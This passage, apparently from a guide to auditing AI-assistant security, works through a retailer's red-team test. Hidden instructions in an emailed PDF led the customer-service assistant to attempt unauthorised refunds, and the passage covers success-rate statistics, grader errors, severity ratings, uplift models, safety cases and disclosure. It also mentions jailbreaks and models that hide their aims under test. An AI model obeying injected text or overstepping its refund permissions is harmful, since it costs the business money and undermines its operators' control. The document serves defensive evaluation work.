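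Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 people. On a selected set of cases, the participants as a group succeeded every time, while automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of them. The retailer should therefore not replace its human testers with software, although more recent software may have narrowed the gap.

These figures don't predict how often a retailer would lose money, because Nasr and colleagues were testing whether each defence could be broken at all and allowed themselves a great deal of computing power. When attacking filters, they also used the filter's own confidence score to guide the search. A stranger who emails the retailer doesn't see that score, and hundreds of failed emails may attract attention. But if the vendor sells the same filter to anyone, the attacker can buy a copy and practise on it in private. The researchers also tested the defences one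 at a time, without payment limits behind them. They still consider filters useful against unskilled attackers, as one part of a wider defence.

The choice of fixed attacks can determine a test's result. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an openly available model, but on none of the closed models. A retailer that rents one of those closed models could run all 95, record no successes and learn almost nothing. By contrast, the 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. Testers who want to begin with existing attacks should choose ones that have succeeded against a strong model.

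NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* likewise calls for evaluations that adapt to the system under test. The retailer's reviewer can ask the vendor whether the attackers knew how the filter worked, whether they could change their attacks after failing, and how many attempts they made. If they didn't know how it worked, couldn't change their attacks, and made only one attempt each, the 99 per cent figure measures only how well the filter resists a list of existing attacks.

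### Two hundred trials of the retail assistant

The retailer's testers combine the two approaches. They spend eight days inventing messages, adjusting each one after it fails, and then keep the best 20, four for each route that an outsider might be able to write to. They run each message ten times, each time on a fresh copy of the system, for a total of 200 trials. These new runs are needed because a message that worked once during the search may have succeeded by chance. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks often failed when repeated on the same model.

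The assistant attempts an unauthorised refund in 6 of the 200 trials, or 3 per cent. The server blocks every attempt above £200.

| Route | Trials | Refunds attempted | Above £200: server blocks | £200 or less: simulator pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email subject or body | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quoted earlier messages | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attachments | 40 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Delivery notes | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
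| Courier's updates | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The server stopped every refund above the limit, but the payment simulator paid the other two, for £140 and £180. Both were on orders belonging to an invented accomplice whose parcels had arrived. The payment rules allowed them because neither order had an earlier refund and the money went back to the card used for the purchase. Under the first result criterion, a person writing from an address with no customer account must obtain no refund. The testers sent their messages from such an address, and those messages caused the payments, so the assistant fails even though the accomplice received the money.

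The four blocked refunds are little evidence of how an informed attacker would fare, because the testers asked for large sums to test the ceiling. An attacker who knows or guesses the limit will ask for £199. If the testers had done the same, the ceiling would have stopped none of the six refunds. The four blocked requests are not especially good evidence about the ceiling itself either. The testers can learn more in an hour by sending requests directly to the payment software for £200, for £200.01, and for two refunds on one order at the same moment.

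The average of 3 per cent also hides the most useful finding, which is that all five successful attempts through attachments used the same PDF. It worked in five of its ten trials. Ten trials give only a rough estimate, but an attacker with that PDF could expect it to work about half the time. If he sent it 50 times, requesting £199 each time, he could expect about 25 refunds, or £4,975, if his accomplices had enough eligible orders. That total is below £5,000, so a daily cap of that amount on automatic refunds would not stop him.

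The retailer could update the fraud filter to recognise the PDF, which would stop this file and perhaps close copies of it. A stronger change, which David C recommends, is to limit a model that reads someone's text to the powers that person should have. Emails from unknown addresses could then no longer lead to a refund, whatever their attachments contained. Either way, because the attack succeeded, the testers can now use the ten tester-days held in reserve. They should use most of them to write new attachments against the changed system, because rerunning the old PDF would be only another fixed test.

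## Turning test results into a judgement of risk

The retailer's assistant attempted a forbidden refund in 6 of 200 trials. The insurer can't tell from this 3 per cent rate alone whether the risk is a nuisance or uninsurable. The reviewer has to work out how much to trust the count, how likely someone who tries many times is to succeed, and how much each success would cost.

### What six successes in 200 trials support

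If the testers ran the same 200 trials again, they might well see four successes or nine. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, and the Wilson interval works well when successes are few. For k successes in n trials, with p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, it runs between the two values of

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

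For 6 in 200, this gives a range of about 1.4 to 6.4 per cent, so the true rate could be anywhere from about half the observed 3 per cent to about double it.

An attacker can try more than once. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 3 per cent, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is 50 per cent at the lower end of the interval for p and 96 per cent at the upper end.

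A system can pass every trial by chance. One with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would get through 300 independent trials without a failure about 5 per cent of the time. As a rule of thumb, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate after n clean trials is 3/n, so testers would need about 3,000 clean trials to bring that limit down to 0.1 per cent.

These figures cover only the attacks that the testers ran. The 20 messages were not a random sample of everything attackers will ever write, so the interval allows for luck in rerunning those messages but not for the chance that a better one exists. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a success rate as an estimate of a quantity that someone must first define by stating the attackers' goals, what counts as success, and the conditions of the attack. If any of these changes,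 so does the quantity. VentureBeat reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when the same model operated a graphical interface. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that the 3.77 per cent success rate of indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol is a share of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

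### Why repeated attempts are not independent

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. This was false for the retailer, since all six successes came from two of the 20 messages. Suppose the PDF works half the time, the courier's update one time in ten, and the other 18 messages never. An attacker who picks one of the 20 at random and sends it 50 times has only about a 10 per cent chance of triggering any refund attempt, because only two of the messages can work. An attacker who already has the PDF has a 97 per cent chance after five emails. Using the average rate of 3 per cent, the formula would give both attackers a 78 per cent chance after 50 emails.

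For the same reason, 200 trials of 20 messages contain less information than 200 trials of different messages. If the reviewer counts messages instead, 2 of 20 worked at least once, which gives a Wilson interval of about 3 to 30 per cent. For the PDF alone, the interval is 24 to 76 per cent. These ranges are wide, but the reviewer can use them to answer questions the insurer might ask, such as how likely a skilled attacker's next message is to be one that works.

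Developers' tests show the same pattern on a larger scale. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives the chance that an attacker breaks GPT-5.6 Sol within a given number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives comparable figures for an older model. The last column below shows the chance expected if attempts were independent.

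| Model tested | One attempt | Number of attempts | Observed success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |

In another test in the same system card, an adaptive attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios against Claude Opus 4.8. Overall, 7 per cent of the attempts succeeded, but the successes were concentrated in the weaker scenarios. The attacker succeeded at least once in only 23 scenarios, whereas a uniform 7 per cent success rate would almost certainly have produced at least one success in all 40.

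Estimating the risk of repeated attempts from an average success rate tends to overstate the danger to a randomly chosen target and understate it for a target with a known weakness. Real attempts also influence each other. Attackers learn from failures, which raises their later chances of success, but Anthropic notes that repeated attempts also make detection more likely.

A better forecast allows the chance of success to vary. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that each harmful request has its own fixed chance and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Testers make n attempts at every request and use the results to estimate a shape parameter, α, which is small when many requests almost never succeed. The forecast for a larger number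 of attempts, N, is then

share broken after N ≈ 1 − (1 − share broken after n) × (n/N)^α.

If attacks succeed on 60 per cent of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, they should succeed on about 80 per cent within 1,000. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler method.

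The formula suits attacks on a model's own judgement but not attacks on hard limits, because it implies that every request eventually succeeds. If payment software always rejects a £201 refund, no number of attempts will get it through. The reviewer should leave such requests out of the calculation and test the limit directly.

### Comparing rates that count different things

A vendor may tell the retailer that attacks succeed against its product half as often as against a competitor's. Before relying on this, the reviewer needs to know how many attempts per request each test allowed. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison in which one jailbreaking method scored 89 per cent and an older one 31 per cent. The newer method was credited with a success if any of 392 answers to a request succeeded, while the older method had only one answer per request. If each answer had a 1 per cent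 chance of success, 392 answers would produce at least one success 98 per cent of the time.

They also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B, an openly available model, repeating each request 50 times with the randomness setting turned up high. At least one answer counted as a success for 83 per cent of the requests. The best jailbreak in a large earlier study had scored 88 per cent, with about 50 attempts allowed. The two studies used different graders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent effect may have come from repetition.

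The ranking of two attacks can depend on the number of attempts. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, an attack that did worse than another on a single attempt had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A reviewer who compares two products should therefore test both with the same attacks and number of attempts, and report the success rates at several points, such as after 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

### When the grader makes mistakes

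The payment simulator's log shows fairly clearly whether a refund went through. Other results need judgement, such as whether the assistant gave a useful answer to somebody who treated it as a free chatbot. Testers often give this work to a language model because people are slow and expensive, but the model sometimes misses real successes and sometimes counts failures as successes. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its specificity is the share of real failures that it recognises.

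Suppose the retailer's testers extend criterion 4 from 100 off-topic requests to 1,000, and the grader marks 50 as successes. That is 5 per cent, exactly the permitted limit. Its sensitivity is 90 per cent and its specificity 98 per cent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

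= (0.05 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.034.

There were probably about 34 real successes. The grader recognised 31 of them, missed 3, and wrongly counted 19 failures as successes. False alarms outnumber misses because real successes are rare, just as most of a filter's alerts are false when attacks are rare. With these error rates, the grader overstates the success rate when the true rate is below about 17 per cent and understates it above that. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the pass mark, so a true limit of 5 per cent becomes an observed limit of 0.02 + (0.90 − 0.02) × 0.05, or 6.4 per cent.

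Passing the assistant on this basis would still be premature, because the sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. If the testers obtained them by checking 200 real successes and 200 real failures by hand, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a range of 0.2 to 5.9 per cent for the true rate. Dividing the same 400 checks into 350 failures and 50 successes narrows the range to 1.0 to 5.8 per cent, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false alarms. Both ranges include the 5 per cent limit, so the testers need more requests and more checks before they can say that the assistant meets the criterion.

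The correction can also produce impossible results. Here, an observed rate of 1 per cent would give a true rate of about minus 1 per cent. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of a job, keeps its corrected figures between 0 and 1 and reports them beside the uncorrected ones to check how much the grader's errors could matter. This is a sensible approach for a review to follow.

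Attacks also change the graders' error rates, which is a more serious difficulty. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated graders with 6,642 human labels on answers that four models gave under attack. On a balanced sample of harmful and harmless answers, the graders did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. This test was unusually hard because another automated grader had already marked every answer in it as harmful, rightly or wrongly. Graders would do much better on plain refusals, but when an attack's success rate is low, the measured rate depends mostly on the hard cases. By the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers harmful (its text swaps the harmful and harmless percentages).

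Repeating an attack makes grader errors more likely to affect the result. If a grader wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless answers, it has an 87 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers, which would make an attack that never worked appear to succeed. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests gave a success rate of 100 per cent when the grader looked only for refusal phrases, 50 per cent when a language model assessed the answers, and about 42 per cent in an informal check by hand.

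Grader errors can also distort comparisons between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems have the same true failure rate of 50 per cent, and the grader is right 80 per cent of the time on both. One system appears to fail 60 per cent of the time and the other 46 per cent, only because the grader makes different kinds of mistake on their answers.

The hand-checked answers therefore have to come from the system under review and from the same kinds of attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests a simpler correction, which multiplies the observed rate by the share of flagged successes that people confirm. In the retailer's case that is 5 per cent × 31/50, or 3.1 per cent. This correction needs fewer checks but leaves out successes the grader missed. People can read all 50 flagged answers in an afternoon and then sample the other 950.

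### From a success rate to a severity rating

The insurer can't judge how serious a weakness is from a success rate alone, even a well-measured one. According to CNAS (2026), an American security policy think tank, officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5 and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department responded with an unprecedented order barring all foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic cut off public access entirely. Anthropic called the weakness "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and its severity remained in dispute.

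Anthropic acknowledges that no agreed framework exists for describing a jailbreak's severity, and has proposed one for cybersecurity. SecurityBrief reports that it runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. According to IT Brief, an assessor scores four things and adds them up for an initial rating:

- capability gain, or how much the jailbreak offers beyond public tools and sources;
- breadth, or how many offensive tasks it works for;
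- ease of weaponisation, or how little skill and effort a practical attack takes;
- discoverability, or how easily others could find it.

The scale should help developers and governments describe a jailbreak in the same terms. It suits deployers poorly because none of its four scores measures what an attack would cost a particular business. For example, a refund trick could lose a shop a lot of money without giving anyone new cyberwarfare abilities.

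For the retailer, the reviewer can combine the success rate with three other facts: effort, reach and damage. Effort is how much work it takes to find the attack and then to repeat it. Reach is who can use the attack and how many times. Damage is the loss from each success and the largest total loss that could build up before somebody notices. Residual risk is what is left after the remaining safeguards reduce one or more of these.

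The labels need definitions that the insurer agrees to before testing. Suppose a "critical" finding breaks a condition of cover. A "high" finding could plausibly cost more than £10,000 in a month or expose many customers' data, a "medium" one could cost £1,000 to £10,000, and a "low" one under £1,000. Suppose also that the testers tried 40 times to reach other customers' data and failed each time.

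| Finding | Success rate | Effort | Reach | Damage | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a PDF | 5 of 10 | Up to 8 tester-days to find, minutes to repeat | Anyone with an email address and accomplices who have orders | Up to £199 an email | Critical |
| False claims of missing parcels | Two per account, by design | About an hour per account | Anyone who can open accounts | £400 an account, £20,000 for a ring with 50 | High |
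| Order lookup with no identity check | 0 of 40 | Unknown | Anyone who can mislead the model | Any customer's address and orders | High |
| Hidden instructions in a courier's update | 1 of 10 | Access to the courier's updates | The courier's staff, or an intruder there | Up to £199 a message | Medium |
| Free use as a chatbot | About 3% | Seconds | Anyone | Pennies an answer | Low |

The PDF is critical because it breaks the insurer's condition on refunds to strangers. The attacker's potential profit also supports this rating. Eight days of skilled work at £50 an hour cost £3,200, and each email brings in about £100 on average, so the attacker recovers his costs after roughly 33 emails.

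The false parcel claims meet criterion 3 but could still cause the largest loss in the table. A reviewer who reported only passes and failures would leave the insurer unaware of this potential loss. The order lookup is rated high risk even though nobody exploited it. Forty failed attempts are still consistent with a success rate of about 7 per cent, so the missing control is better evidence of the risk than the number of failed attempts.

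The reviewer should rate each finding again after the retailer fixes it. If the retailer stops emails from unknown addresses from leading to refunds, the attacker's accomplices can still send the PDF from their own addresses, because they are customers. The fix removes most of the risk only if the payment software also counts every refund against the two-claim limit, whatever prompted it. An accomplice with the PDF then gains no more than one who lies about a parcel, so the remaining risk is the same as in the second row.

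### An uplift model for large-scale harm

This way of rating works for losses that the retailer can count, but it works badly for a model that might help somebody make a weapon, because nobody has a log of past attempts and a single success could be catastrophic. For that case, Clymer and colleagues set out a way to calculate uplift, which is the extra harm that people cause because the assistant exists. The calculation starts from the time testers need to get past the safeguards and estimates how many would-be attackers would give up because of the delay.

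The expected harm in a year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here, a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after t days of work. The integral is the average chance of success over all the people who try. Threat experts estimate a, D and f(t). They also estimate p(t) for people with no assistant and for people with an assistant that has no safeguards. They use tests of what the model can do to make the second estimate of p(t).

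The safeguards enter through the testers' curves of requests fulfilled against evasion time, including the time added for account bans. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the period of the test. This produces E(r), the total evasion time for r requests, as a range of possible values with probabilities. If a novice would make Q requests a day without safeguards, r requests take r/Q days, so

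p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

In words, someone who faces safeguards gets as far after the working time plus the evasion time as they would have got after the working time alone. The uplift is the difference between the harm with the safeguarded assistant and the harm with none:

U = R_post − R_none.

The paper's formula for R_none mistakenly uses p_pre, the chance of success with an unprotected assistant. With p_pre, uplift could never be positive, because safeguards can only slow a person down compared with an unprotected assistant. The formula makes sense with p_none, which the paper defines but never uses.

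Suppose a harmful project needs 90 requests and a novice makes 3 a day. With an unprotected assistant, the project takes 30 days. If evading the safeguards takes an extra half a day per request, the project takes 45 days longer, or 75 in total. If the novice instead spends 5 days finding a universal jailbreak that then works every time, the project takes 35 days.

To convert days into an estimate of risk, suppose that 20 people a year make an attempt, only those who finish can succeed, and one in ten of them does. The table adds invented figures for how long people keep trying.

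| Situation | Days needed | People who persist that long | Successes a year | Uplift, in successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 2% | 0.04 | 0 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Half a day of evasion per request | 75 | 10% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Universal jailbreak after 5 days | 35 | 45% | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The safeguards remove 83 per cent of the uplift, but one lasting universal jailbreak restores most of it, so fast patching is very important. If a daily patch stopped every jailbreak and a new one always took 5 days to find, each day's 3 requests would require 5 days of searching. The project would then take 180 days, and the assistant would offer little advantage over working without it.

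Clymer and colleagues also use the model to decide how quickly a developer must react. They simulate many attempts that begin at different times, then let all the safeguards fail on a chosen day. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still needed time to finish their projects. A developer that promises to respond within one month would therefore be quick enough in this example, but too slow for a harm that takes only days to cause.

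### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. The right-hand column gives ways each assumption could fail.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks | A better assistant shortens the whole project |
| A fixed number of attempts occurs each year, spread evenly | News of an attack inspires several more |
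| Attempts are independent | One person publishes a working jailbreak or method |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It encourages people who would never have tried, or makes a success more damaging |
| People make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards | Someone blocked on one question finds the answer in a book |
| People make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more | A team divides the work, or software makes the requests |

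A developer can easily handle some of these cautiously, for example by assuming twice as many attempts or more requests a day. The fourth is harder because the model has no term for people whom the assistant itself encourages. The developer could raise *a*, the number of attempts, for the safeguarded assistant only, but would have little evidence about how much.

### The tree of claims

A number from the model isn't yet a reason to release anything. Clymer and colleagues put it inside a safety case, a structured argument in which each claim depends on narrower claims that somebody can check. In condensed form, theirs runs as follows:

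- The assistant does not raise a class of risk above a set threshold.
  - The only way it could do so is by helping novices along one known route to harm.
  - While the safeguards and policies stay in place, the risk along that route remains below the threshold.
    - The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within one month.
    - The tests give a cautious estimate of the risk one month ahead.
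      - The main red-team test is cautious: the requests are representative, the safeguards match the real ones or are weaker, the testers are better than novices, and the model behaves as it will in use.
      - The separate test of account bans is cautious.
      - The uplift model is cautious, both now and if the safeguards suddenly fail.
    - The resulting estimate is below the threshold.
  - The developer keeps the safeguards in place for as long as people use the assistant.

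The layout helps a reviewer see which claims are affected when one part of the argument fails. If the testers are weaker than real attackers, the main test is no longer conservative, and every claim that depends on it loses its support. The reviewer can also see that many of the claims ultimately rest on expert judgement, and that the one-month promise rests on the developer's own policy. An outside reviewer should ask who the experts were, whether they worked for the developer and how far they disagreed, and should look for a past case in which the developer did restrict a product within a month.

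Anthropic published an argument of this general kind in May 2025, in a report on a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. The report summarises the threat, describes the planned safeguards and the evidence for them, and then assesses whether they are sufficient. An appendix gives preliminary results from an uplift trial that used a recently discovered jailbreak. Such a trial measures part of what the uplift model otherwise has to estimate.

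### How far to trust the uplift model

Most of the model's inputs are guesses. Nobody knows how many people a year would attempt a given atrocity or how long they would persist. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They advise caution whenever a safety case depends heavily on the model's details.

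That reply is stronger for some uses of the model than for others. In the toy case, if 200 people a year made an attempt instead of 20, every figure for successes and uplift would be ten times larger, and a risk well below the threshold could end up far above it. The safeguards would still remove 83 per cent of the uplift, because the number of attempts and the damage from each cancel out of the comparison. The guess about persistence does change that percentage. If 30 per cent of people, rather than 10 per cent, would carry on for 75 days, the safeguards would remove only 42 per cent of the uplift. A reviewer can reasonably use the model to compare safeguards and to find the guesses that matter most. A claim that the risk is below an absolute threshold needs much more support, and should come with a range of results for different inputs.

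Harms that need few requests are a more basic problem. If evading the safeguards takes half a day per request, it adds 45 days to a project of 90 requests but only half a day to one that needs a single answer. Clymer and colleagues concede that their case is hard to justify for such harms, and they leave open the question of harms that unfold too fast for a developer to respond. Refund fraud is one of these harms, so the retailer's reviewer should use the severity table instead.

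A broad category with many routes to harm is also difficult to test, because no set of requests can cover them all. One suggestion is to test tasks that are especially easy or especially close to legitimate work, because someone who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the rest. This is plausible, but the developer has to show that the chosen tasks really are the easier ones. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the argument that safeguards prevent misuse as one of several a developer could make. A developer might instead argue that its model can't give dangerous help even without safeguards, or that society has become better at withstanding the harm.

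The remaining objection is that a model might behave well under test and differently in use. Clymer and colleagues answer that test and use are so similar that only a few things could cause such a difference, such as poisoned training data or a model that deliberately hides its aims. They find these causes implausible because hardly anyone able to poison a model would want to help novices build weapons, and a model with its own aims would be unlikely to want that either. They add that language models did not appear able to deceive reliably enough to get through safety testing.

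The argument about motives still seems reasonable for this harm. The argument about ability dates from May 2025, and a reviewer shouldn't repeat it for a newer model without new evidence. Neither argument applies to harms a model could cause by acting on its own, because those harms wouldn't require a novice and the main concern would be the model's aims.

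## Reporting the conclusion and keeping it valid

The retailer's reviewer now has a list of rated findings, and the top one is that a stranger can trigger refunds with a PDF. The insurer needs a written conclusion about a named version of the assistant, with enough detail to judge how the reviewer reached it and how long it will remain valid.

### What the report contains

*Audit Cards* (2025), a study of how evaluators report on AI systems, lists six kinds of context that readers need: who the auditors are, the scope, the methods, the access and resources, the integrity of the process, and how others can review the work. Most of the reports it examined left out crucial details such as the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest or the access they had. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, also wants assessors to disclose their assumptions and which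 version of the system they examined (CDT, 2025). The table applies this advice to the retailer, again with invented details.

| Part | In the report on the retail assistant |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | Names and experience of the lead reviewer and three testers; who chose and paid the firm; its other work for the retailer |
| Scope | Customer and staff versions; each exclusion and the reason for it |
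| Version | Configuration 1.0, recorded on 7 September, and configuration 1.1, recorded on 5 October |
| Criteria | The five result criteria in full, with dated amendments |
| Access | Everything the retailer owns; black-box access to the rented model |
| Work done | 45 tester-days on configuration 1.0 and 10 on 1.1; attempts made in each test; how people checked automated graders |
| Findings | Rating, success rate and effort for each, and the retailer's response |
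| Limits | Developer's statements that the reviewer did not verify; attacks that nobody tried |
| Conclusion | The reviewer's judgement, followed by the conditions under which it holds |

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their work well enough for another auditor to reproduce it. They would also let the company see a draft and correct factual errors. If the reviewer has misread the filter's threshold, the retailer can point this out and the reviewer changes the figure. If the retailer objects that no real fraudster would write such a PDF, it is disputing the finding, so the reviewer prints the objection with a reply and leaves the rating alone unless the retailer offers new evidence.

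### Fixing, retesting and accepting risk

The retailer chooses the remedy itself so that the reviewer stays independent. It decides that an email from an address with no customer account can no longer lead to a refund. It also makes the payment software count every refund against the limit of two per account.

This first fix fails a different criterion, which requires the assistant to settle at least 95 per cent of honest claims correctly. In configuration 1.0, the assistant settled 968 of 1,000 correctly. Forty of those 968 came from customers writing from an email address that wasn't on their account, and the fix blocks all 40, leaving 928. The retailer therefore has the assistant answer such emails with a login link and handle the claim once the customer has signed in. The assistant then settles 965 claims correctly, and the reviewer records the result as configuration 1.1.

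The testers then send the original PDF ten more times. It used to work about half the time, so if nothing had changed, the chance of ten failures in a row would be about 1 in 1,000. Ten failures are therefore good evidence that this file has stopped working. They are much weaker evidence about other files, because an attack that works 10 per cent of the time has a 35 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row.

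To find out whether the engineers fixed the weakness or just blocked one file, the testers write 12 variations of the PDF, give the engineers six and keep the rest. If the six shared files fail but some of the withheld ones work, the engineers have probably only taught the filter to recognise certain wording. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, likewise allows its staff to withhold some attack texts to verify a fix. The testers spend most of their ten reserve days on new attacks, including some from the registered addresses of invented accomplices.

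Two risks rated high remain. A ring with 50 accounts could take £20,000 through false claims of missing parcels, but the finance director judges that stricter checks would drive away too many customers. The order lookup has no identity check, because adding one means rebuilding part of the login software. No tester got through the lookup in 40 attempts, so the retailer accepts this risk until 31 March or the next change of model, whichever comes first.

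For each accepted risk, the retailer records who accepted it, the largest plausible loss, the safeguards that still limit that loss, and when the acceptance ends. The insurer sees these records because it may have to pay for the losses, and it is free to refuse. A failed criterion still counts as failed after the retailer accepts the risk.

The criteria need amending because they specify the day-one configuration and 45 tester-days, but configuration 1.1 has had only ten. The insurer agrees in writing to accept ten tester-days of new attacks on the refund routes and a full rerun of the automated tests. This is a weaker search than the original, so the reviewer gives both tester-day figures beside the conclusion.

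### Wording the conclusion

The two levels of assurance call for different wording. Suppose that configuration 1.1 meets all five criteria. A limited-assurance conclusion might read:

> Our work was less extensive than a reasonable assurance engagement requires, and it provides substantially less assurance. Based on this work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the retail assistant, in configuration 1.1 as recorded on 5 October, did not meet the five criteria in all material respects.

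The reasonable-assurance version would be:

> In our opinion, the retail assistant, in configuration 1.1 as recorded on 5 October, met the five criteria in all material respects.

Both need the same addition:

> The criteria concern attacks by three testers, who spent 45 tester-days on an earlier configuration and 10 on this one. Other attackers may succeed. We relied on the developer's statements about its model without verifying them. The order lookup has no identity check, and the retailer has accepted this risk until 31 March or the next model change.

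To give the second conclusion, the reviewer needs better evidence that the test results are right. The reviewer could watch a sample of trials, compare the testers' logs with the payment simulator's, and confirm each day that nobody has changed the configuration.

With the limited form, a reviewer who searches less is more likely to be able to say truthfully that nothing came to light. If the testers had spent only one day on attachments, they might have missed the PDF and given configuration 1.0 a clean conclusion. The insurer should therefore read the description of the work before the conclusion.

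When the assistant fails a criterion or evidence is missing, the reviewer has to modify the conclusion.

| Situation | Conclusion | Core of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers 9 per cent of off-topic requests and meets the other four criteria | Qualified, because the failure is confined to one minor matter | "Except for its answers to off-topic requests, the assistant met the criteria" |
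| A stranger can obtain refunds, as in configuration 1.0 | Adverse, because the insurer's decision depends on this | "The assistant did not meet the criteria" |
| The retailer forbids tests of delivery notes, and everything else passes | Qualified, because the missing evidence concerns one route | "Except for any failures that tests of delivery notes might have revealed, the assistant met the criteria" |
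| The retailer withholds its refund logs and any test copy of the payment software | None, which accountants call a disclaimer | "We could not obtain enough evidence and express no conclusion" |

The choice between a qualified and an adverse conclusion depends on how far the problem spreads and how much it matters to the intended reader. The insurer announced before testing that it would refuse cover if a stranger could obtain any refund, so a qualified "except for" conclusion would badly understate the failure of configuration 1.0. The reviewer should keep that failure in the report because it shows that the retailer's own checks had missed a serious weakness, even though the retailer would presumably prefer a report limited to configuration 1.1.

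### Telling the developer and other affected companies

The PDF may also work against other companies' assistants, since many of them rent the same model. In ordinary software security, people who find a weakness usually tell the maker privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish. *From bugs to bypasses*, a September 2025 joint post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute (AISI), considers how far this practice suits AI safeguards.

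They use the term "safeguard bypass" for a way around a model's protections. Professional Security, a trade publication, reports that they drew on the NCSC's existing toolkit for vulnerability disclosure and on the Institute's experience of judging the Gray Swan competition. They distinguish bounty programmes from disclosure programmes for bypasses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they recommend that a developer:

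- define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success;
- review its safeguards internally and deal with the first weaknesses before it opens the programme;
- make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique reference numbers and tools for copying and sharing them.

They also warn that sorting and managing reports can take a lot of work, that a developer needs good basic security first, and that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. Their open questions include how to handle attacks that work on several models, and how to judge a weakness when nobody knows where the model is in use. The retailer's reviewer can help with the second question, because the developer may regard the PDF as a minor curiosity until it learns that the file moved £320 in ten trials.

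A good report to the developer is short and specific. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends including the system, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the policy it violates and how often the bad output appears. For the PDF, the reviewer would include the model version, the file and the five successes in ten trials.

*Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between ordinary vulnerability disclosure and AI security, argues that adapting the existing processes is bound to fail, partly because nobody has settled who owns a vulnerability in an AI system. The PDF case illustrates this difficulty, since the model followed the hidden instruction, the filter let the file through, and the retailer had allowed a stranger's email to lead to a refund. But the reviewer can notify all three companies without deciding which is most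 to blame. Disputed ownership is a bigger obstacle when each company waits for another to pay for the repair.

Transluce's policy gives a workable timetable for disclosing security vulnerabilities. Its staff generally tell the affected developer first and publish within 60 days, unless both sides agree to a delay and the developer is making an honest effort to fix the problem. They may also alert other developers whose systems could have the same weakness. The timetable applies only where a specific technical fix exists. For other flaws, the staff decide case by case whether to give any warning. The timetable would cover the retailer's refund permission, which clearly had a specific fix, but not a model's general tendency to obey hidden text. Reporting that tendency privately still helps the developer, which can train the next version on the example.

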